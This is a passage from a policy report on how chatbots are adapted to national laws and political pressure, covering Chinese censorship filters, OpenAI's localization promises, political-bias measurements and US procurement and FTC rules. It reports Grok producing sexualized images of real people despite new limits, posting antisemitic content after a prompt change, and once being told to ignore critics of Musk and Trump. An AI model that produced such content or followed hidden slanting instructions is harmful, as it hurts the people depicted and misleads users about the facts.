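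The team then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 45,746 pairs. In some pairs, the rejected answer cited the right rule but responded in the wrong way, and in others it responded in the right way but cited a wrong rule. The trained model chose the right kind of response 47% of the time and mentioned 52% of the relevant rules. The paper describes it as better than GPT-4-turbo on every measure, but in the paper's results, 14.9% of the rules it cited matched the expected ones, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4-turbo. Raters from nine countries preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o's for helpfulness and harmlessness.

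The rules can be wrong. The paper gives the example of a national Indian ban on cow slaughter that some states depart from, but India has no such national law because the states legislate on the matter. A model would repeat a mistake like this confidently, whether it was in the training data or in a supplied policy. A company using either method needs local lawyers to check the text, and to check it again whenever the law changes.

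Yin and colleagues offer a sensible way to handle a missing location when the user is planning to do something. The model can help with a gift or a journey and mention where it might cause offence or break a law. This doesn't work for the Holocaust post, because the answer itself may be offensive or illegal.

Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models follow instructions much better. For example, the claude.ai system prompt greatly reduced Claude Fable 5.1's harmful answers. But that prompt states one company's general policy, so the result does not show how well current models would apply fifty different national laws.

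### Blocking software around Chinese chatbots

Chinese companies already run filters around their models on a large scale. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied these filters in five chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they sent each of the 240 versions to every service five times and compared what appeared on the screen with what the service had sent to the user's computer.

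| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common point of blocking | Share of the service's blocks at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | During or after the answer | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | During or after the answer | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | During or after the answer | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | Before the answer | 74% |
| Doubao | 14 | Before the answer | 89% |

These counts cover only the separate software, not refusals or official phrasing from the model itself, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean it is the most open service.

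Filters that checked the question were consistent because they examined the same text each time. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five attempts, and in Chinese all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" These filters react to the subject before the model has written an answer, so they also block questions that the model would have answered with the government's own account.

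Filters that checked the answer were much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked the answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. A model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions may contain a phrase that triggers the filter. The filters could also block plain, correct answers. Asked in English who leads China, Qwen named Xi Jinping, and its filter replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

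Filtering also varied by language. Qwen's question filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but the service usually answered both in full when they were asked in Chinese. A developer who tunes a filter in one language therefore cannot assume that it will work the same way in another.

Several services also use web search, which brings in text that no training filter has checked. Kimi made nearly a third of its blocks after the search had finished but before the answer began. DeepSeek blocked most of the answers that used web search and few of those that didn't. But it may search more often for sensitive news, so the search itself may not be the cause.

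Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter must either make the user wait for the complete text or risk blocking an answer after part of it has been sent. In the study, users sometimes saw a response appear and then vanish. The blocked answers that DeepSeek and Qwen had sent to the user's computer were on average nearly as long as complete ones, and Baidu-Chat sent complete answers but displayed only a fragment. When a service blocked a question after a search, the search results had already reached the computer. A company that must keep a text from reaching a user has failed once the text is on the user's computer, even if the user never notices it.

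The services did not explain these blocks well. Qwen's warning began by reporting a connection problem. Doubao's refusals looked like ordinary answers, and when DeepSeek refused a question, users could not tell whether the refusal came from the filter or the model. In several of these cases the software had recorded the reason, so the services could easily have provided better notices.

Such filters are useful to a company that wants one model for many countries because they are separate from the model's weights. Another business can host DeepSeek's weights abroad without DeepSeek's filter, but the limits trained into the weights remain.

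### Grok's limits on images by country

In January 2026, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI applied different rules to the same system in different countries. Users had been getting the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On 14 January, X announced two limits. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. X would also block the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by DW. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also describes a worldwide rule for edited images and a local rule for generated ones. TechSpot lists the United Kingdom among the places where the local block applies.

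The worldwide rule makes sense for this kind of harm. An altered photograph harms the person in it wherever the user lives, and the ban restricts other users very little. A worldwide rule also avoids the errors that come from estimating a user's location.

The limits did not cover every way of reaching the image tool. The day after the announcement, Associated Press reporters found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's separate website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could also still generate pictures of people in bikinis. The country block was meant to apply only where such images are illegal, so the California result doesn't show that it failed.

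In a harder test, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and asked the chatbot to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Between 14 and 16 January it fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua, including 17 where the reporter had said the image would be used to humiliate the person. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public account had improved by then. The model could evidently still make the images, and the new limits covered only some of the ways to access it.

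Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok altogether, which is the risk a company takes when it applies its home rule abroad. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people later took effect, in the first week of December 2026, and asks whether Europe needed the new rule or should have enforced its existing ones. The British regulator was also still reporting on its own Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). A company that blocks by country has to follow such changes in every market, which it could avoid by removing the function everywhere.

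### OpenAI's rules for localization

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, describes the company's approach to national versions of ChatGPT. It presents localization as a way for countries that can't build a leading model to adapt one. Some limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. For example, the models must not enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to erode participation in civic processes.

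The company makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT will also identify anything it has added.

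OpenAI names a school project in Estonia as its pilot. OpenAI (2025) announced the project as a plan to give secondary school students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, its version for education. By May 2026, the project had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI (2026). The Estonian version uses prompts customized to the country's teaching and culture, according to OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*. This makes it at least partly an example of the supplied-policy design.

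The changes are modest and useful. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make ChatGPT ask students guiding questions instead of just giving them answers. The foundation that runs the programme also wants ChatGPT to refer students in distress to Estonia's emergency number, 112, and local youth services instead of telling them to call 911. This is a good argument for localization, since advice that is right in the United States could be dangerous in Estonia. But none of these changes requires ChatGPT to withhold a political fact, so the pilot is an easy test of OpenAI's promises.

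The United Arab Emirates would be a harder case. On the day OpenAI published its rules, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. G42 is an AI group chaired by the president's brother, the national security adviser. OpenAI would post-train an existing model because training a new one would cost too much. The adapted model would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

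A chatbot that did so would probably break the rule about the balance of facts, if the rule applied. But OpenAI promises to follow that rule in products it provides directly to consumers, and a version for government staff may not count as one. UAE residents could still use the global ChatGPT. According to Albergotti, OpenAI plans to adapt the global version to local law and to tell users when a restriction affects their request.

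OpenAI does not appear to have announced the release of the Emirati version. It signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, including a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to government, businesses and schools. Neither Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) nor Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) mentions a localized ChatGPT. The project may have been delayed, dropped or absorbed into the wider deal.

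One of the November agreements shows where supplied rules work well. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form AI systems can read, starting with food imports. The system helps officials check applications, each assessment can be traced to a particular rule, and an official makes the final decision. Speech laws offer few of these advantages because their wording is often vague and nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

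### When the law forbids the notice

OpenAI can keep its disclosure promise where a law bans some content but allows the company to tell users about the ban. Albergotti gives the example of a country that prohibits promoting LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

Even then, OpenAI can break its promise about balance. Suppose the law bans arguments for gay rights but not arguments against them. If ChatGPT removes only the banned arguments, the remaining answer is one-sided. The user learns from the notice that something is missing, but may not learn what, and so can't restore the balance. Declining the whole question would at least avoid a slanted answer. OpenAI can therefore keep both promises more easily if ChatGPT withholds more than the law requires.

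The promises become impossible to keep if a government also forbids the notice. It might order a company to remove a subject and keep the order secret, or a court might treat the notice itself as an insult to the ruler. OpenAI would then have four options:

- It could publish the notice and break the law.
- It could omit the material silently and break its promise to users.
- It could show every user in the country a general warning that answers may be incomplete. This might be legal, but it would not identify the affected answers or the type of information removed, as OpenAI has promised to do.
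- It could stop offering ChatGPT there.

Disclosing the order in another country might help researchers and journalists, but the person reading the altered answer would still not know it had been altered. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which commitment it would drop. Until it does, users can rely on disclosure only as far as local law allows, and the users who most need it live in the countries that restrict it most.

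The design also affects whether a service can give users an honest notice. Software that blocks an answer can record the rule it applied and show the user a fixed explanation. A model with the policy in its prompt can cite the policy, though it may sometimes fail to. If post-training has taught a model to avoid a subject, any reason the model gives is only a guess. A company that intends to tell users when it omits something for legal reasons therefore has good reason to keep national rules out of the model's weights. That isn't enough by itself, since the Chinese services' software often recorded a block without explaining it to the user.

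Outsiders could check OpenAI's promises without internal access to its models by sending the same questions from several countries, having people compare the facts in the answers, and counting the facts left out without notice. They would miss any fact that OpenAI had removed in every country, because the answers would match.

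## When tuning follows an owner's or a government's politics

No American law dictates which political views a chatbot may express, whereas China's rules in effect do. An American company still has to choose how to train its model to answer political questions, and its choices can reflect the politics of an owner, an employee or a government customer. Since 2025 the US government has also promoted its own definition of political neutrality in AI. To judge whether any of this changes a model's politics, researchers have to measure them, and the most common method has a serious weakness.

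### Chatbots on political quizzes

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. These multiple-choice questionnaires place a person on a political scale or match them with a party. Ten of the tests put most of the models left of centre, while the Nolan Test rated most of them centrist. On the Political Compass, whose two scales run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions, where negative scores are left-wing, and −4.19 on social questions, where negative scores are libertarian.

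Rozado also tested five base models. They scored close to the centre, but Rozado calls this inconclusive evidence that post-training creates the leaning. The base models failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models. When the base models did answer, a human reader agreed with the software's interpretation only 56% of the time. Picking answers at random also gives a score near the centre, as does a mixture of strong views that cancel out. Tam's base model, which sounded conservative in one sentence and progressive in another, might look moderate on average.

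The leaning could therefore come from the pretraining corpus and become visible only once a model has learned to answer questions. It could also come from the instructions given to raters, or from ChatGPT's answers, which other developers have used as training data. Rozado warns against treating the results as evidence that companies introduced the leaning deliberately.

A company could shift a model's politics with relatively little training data. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 short texts, some from left-leaning magazines and authors and some generated to match, and its results on political tests moved left. Fine-tuning on about 32,000 right-leaning texts moved them right. A third version, trained on material from a think tank that tries to reconcile the two sides, scored near the centre. The left-leaning set contained 7.6 million tokens, and Apertus's pretraining used about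 two million times as many.

### Open answers instead of forced choices

A multiple-choice test makes a model choose positions it might never express unprompted. GPT-4 gave no usable answer to Rozado's questions 33% of the time, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences, and the software then repeated the question up to ten times. GPT-4's score therefore partly reflects answers it gave only after repeated prompting.

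Röttger and colleagues objected in 2024 that results like these depend on the forced format and the wording of the questions, and compared the political compass to a spinning arrow. Rozado replied that the results were consistent, since scores varied by a median of only 8% between retakes with different surrounding text. This answers the objection that the scores are random, but the format could still bias them, because a format that pushes answers to the left will do so every time. Rozado accepts that concern and recommends studying open answers. Khan and colleagues' test with a neutral option showed how much the format can matter.

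The political leaning a study finds also depends on its questionnaire. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that earlier models' answers about moral values mostly resembled those of politically conservative people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study in which 76% of 43 models preferred the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race, but objects that researchers keep using tests designed for humans instead of tasks that people give to chatbots.

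Rozado's follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), combined such tests with measures of free text, including how closely a model's wording resembles that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Most chat models still came out left of centre, so the tests' forced format is unlikely to have created the whole leaning.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues measured models' opinions indirectly. They had a panel of models describe about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourably its own description portrayed the person. Models from different parts of the world rated different kinds of figures more favourably, and the same model's ratings changed with the language. American models also differed from one another, mainly over progressive values.

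This design cannot separate a company's deliberate decisions from the effects of its corpus and raters, so the title is stronger than the evidence supports.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Cause and effect are easier to trace in Grok because Elon Musk's xAI has explained several changes that altered the chatbot's political answers. All three changes described here were to the system prompt.

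In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without Musk's involvement, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said an unauthorized change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, require a review of every change, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

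At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind Grok's account on X brought back a set of old instructions, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One was "You tell it like it is", as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. Others told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Grok then repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, deleted some of the posts and removed the code.

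A few days earlier, xAI had also added a line to its published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that line on 8 July. In its statement, xAI blamed the old instructions, and outsiders cannot tell how much the newer line contributed.

A Turkish court restricted access to Grok that week because its output had insulted President Erdogan. Repairing the prompt did not settle that problem, because a version of Grok that no longer praised Hitler could still write satire about Erdogan. Such satire is lawful in most countries but could lead to prosecution in Turkey.

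In these episodes, a few sentences in a system prompt changed what Grok wrote to everyone on X within hours, and deleting them worked about as quickly. The episodes also show that developers can't reliably predict the effects of such instructions. In May, an instruction about one political topic affected Grok's answers on other topics. In July, instructions about tone and engagement changed the substance of its answers, because Grok, in matching the tone of extremist posts, also agreed with them.

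xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is a fair account of what had changed, but an incomplete account of why Grok wrote those posts. A prompt can only draw out what the model is able to produce. Grok's pretraining had evidently supplied the material, and its post-training had not suppressed it strongly enough to withstand an instruction to be blunt. InstructGPT's toxicity results showed a similar weakness. Giving xAI's old instructions to other companies' models would show how much of the fault lay in Grok's training.

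Training is slower to change than a written instruction and harder to inspect. Rozado had to assemble tens of thousands of texts, and a developer who wants to undo such training must return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it. The side effects can also spread, as they did in Naseh and colleagues' experiment with restricted answers about Taiwan. Users found the February instruction because they could read it. If xAI had instead trained Grok to distrust critics of Musk and Trump, people could have detected the preference only by comparing many answers.

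Later measurements do not show Grok to be consistently right-wing. In July 2025 the software-testing company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to several models and scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is the centre and higher numbers are further left. Grok 4 scored 0.655, almost the same as Claude Opus 4 at 0.646, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.745. Grok 4 Fast also refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks, whichever government they criticized. These results are for the model in general and are weak evidence of how Grok's account on X behaves, because a different prompt can apply there.

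### Federal rules on buying AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler posts. It sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they should be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

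The neutrality principle prohibits developers only from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so a leaning that a model picks up from its corpus or its raters would not violate it. It also allows partisan judgements that the user asked for or can readily find out about. Grok's February instruction protected two politicians, one of them the president, but users could read the prompt that contained it, so a supplier could argue that the instruction complied.

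In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report violations. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies don't have to apply the guidance to national security systems, though Vought encourages them to. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

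At a minimum, an agency must ask for the supplier's acceptable use policy, summaries of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a channel for complaints. For more sensitive uses, it can also ask about system prompts, filters, bias test results, and any training done abroad. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules, which would cover the kind of localization OpenAI has discussed with the United Arab Emirates. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

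Unlike China's technical standard, the guidance sets no question bank or pass mark. This gives developers more freedom but makes agencies dependent on what suppliers choose to test. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Other agencies have since written rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). On 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, the GSA issued a version that incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for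 new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance in support of the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would reach beyond government purchases. It published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026 and accepted public comments until 31 July. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

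Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company that secretly steers its chatbot's answers towards an ideological goal deceives consumers. The reasoning is that companies present their chatbots, openly or by implication, as tools for getting accurate answers, and consumers reasonably rely on that. A company could avoid the problem by disclosing its objectives. The draft distinguishes such steering from hallucination, in which a model makes up facts by mistake, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026).

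The proposal also targets state governments. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI Act appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict. Colorado has since repealed the act, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* explains that the proposed statement would not be a binding rule or create new duties. Companies would still learn from it what the FTC might sue over, which could change how they train their models.

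Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the First Amendment forbids the whole approach. They accept that the FTC could act against hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers, or against false claims that a product prevents disease. But they regard most answers as the developer's non-commercial speech, like the text of an encyclopedia or a news programme. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a government may not "un-bias" private expression that it considers biased.

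The FTC replies that it would only be holding companies to their own promises. That argument works for a promise someone can check, such as a claim that a model has no political instructions in its prompt, but less well for a promise of objectivity. To find a violation there, the FTC would have to decide which answers are objective.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published measures of political bias in late 2025, as the administration's campaign intensified. Anthropic had reported on political bias in its models since February 2025 and now released an automated test. The test gives a model pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same subject, such as one to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and one to argue for the Republican approach. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued. It separately checks whether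 the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

On 1,350 such pairs, Anthropic reported these shares of even-handed results:

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, especially as a Claude model did the grading. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts, and the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

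Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which measures how a model treats its users, and left of centre on Promptfoo's statements, which measure the model's own political position. Both results can hold because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one of them when it has to choose.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 open-ended prompts, some neutral and others loaded towards the left or the right. A GPT-5 model marks an answer down if it states political opinions as its own, covers only one side, dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's emotional language, or declines to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any political bias, but most of those answers are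 not about politics, so the rate among political answers is probably much higher.

| Standard | What it asks for | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and budget guidance | Truthful answers, with no deliberate partisan judgements hidden from the user | The agency buying the model, largely from the supplier's documents |
| FTC proposal | No undisclosed ideological goal | The FTC, case by case |
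| Anthropic's test | Equally good help for opposing requests | A Claude model |
| OpenAI's measure | No volunteered opinions, one-sided coverage, loaded language or needless refusals | A GPT-5 model |

These standards can conflict. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that human activity is warming the climate and another asks for an essay arguing that it isn't. Equally persuasive essays would do well on Anthropic's main measure, but the second would mislead a reader about the science. A model that adds a correction only to the second essay is being truthful but may lose points for treating the two users differently. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's concession that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

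### Whether neutrality removes values or chooses them

Supporters of the federal rules see neutrality as the removal of something developers added, and this describes some real cases. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for pictures where that would be false. Removing the adjustment makes such pictures more accurate. Similarly, xAI restored Grok's earlier behaviour by deleting a one-line instruction about Musk and Trump.

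Critics answer that deleting such a line would not remove most of a model's politics. Beaudet, summarizing an industry group's comments to the FTC, writes that outputs reflect a model's training data and its designers' choices. The group's example is facial recognition, which developers fine-tune to work equally well on black and white faces, correcting a bias and making the system more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to reduce discrimination makes a system less accurate. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), ZwillGen also argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

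Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments* (2026) add that only some of a model's behaviour can be judged for accuracy, such as the dates it gives. Whether an answer about abortion should begin with the law, the medical procedure or the moral dispute is a matter of judgement, and training rewards one choice or another even if nobody at the company thinks of it as political.

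The government's critics also note that the order's original text gives diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of an ideological dogma and includes no conservative counterpart. Vought's guidance omits the example when it restates the principle. A supplier who wants to keep a contract has a clear reason to worry about answers that sound progressive and less reason to worry about answers that sound conservative.

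Both sides are right about different cases. A developer that has added a particular instruction or adjustment can compare the model with an earlier version and remove the addition. But a company that trains a model to be neutral on politics in general has no value-free version to return to, because the base model picks up partisan voices from its prompts and the neutral tone comes from raters or written rules.

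Neutrality also depends on the country. Americans disagree over whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone, so an even-handed answer in the United States gives both positions similar weight. In Britain the main parties all support a public health service, so the same answer would give a fringe position too much weight. OpenAI began its measurements with American English, and a model tuned to do well on them may give British users a culturally specific answer that its developer has measured as unbiased.

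Neutrality is a choice, but some versions of it are better than others. A company can publish its rule, apply it to both parties and let outsiders repeat the test, as Anthropic did by releasing its method. Users can then see what the company chose and object to it. A federal agency, as a customer, can also reasonably ask for a nonpartisan assistant. The FTC would have more influence than any customer, because its view of which goals count as ideological could affect the chatbots everyone uses.
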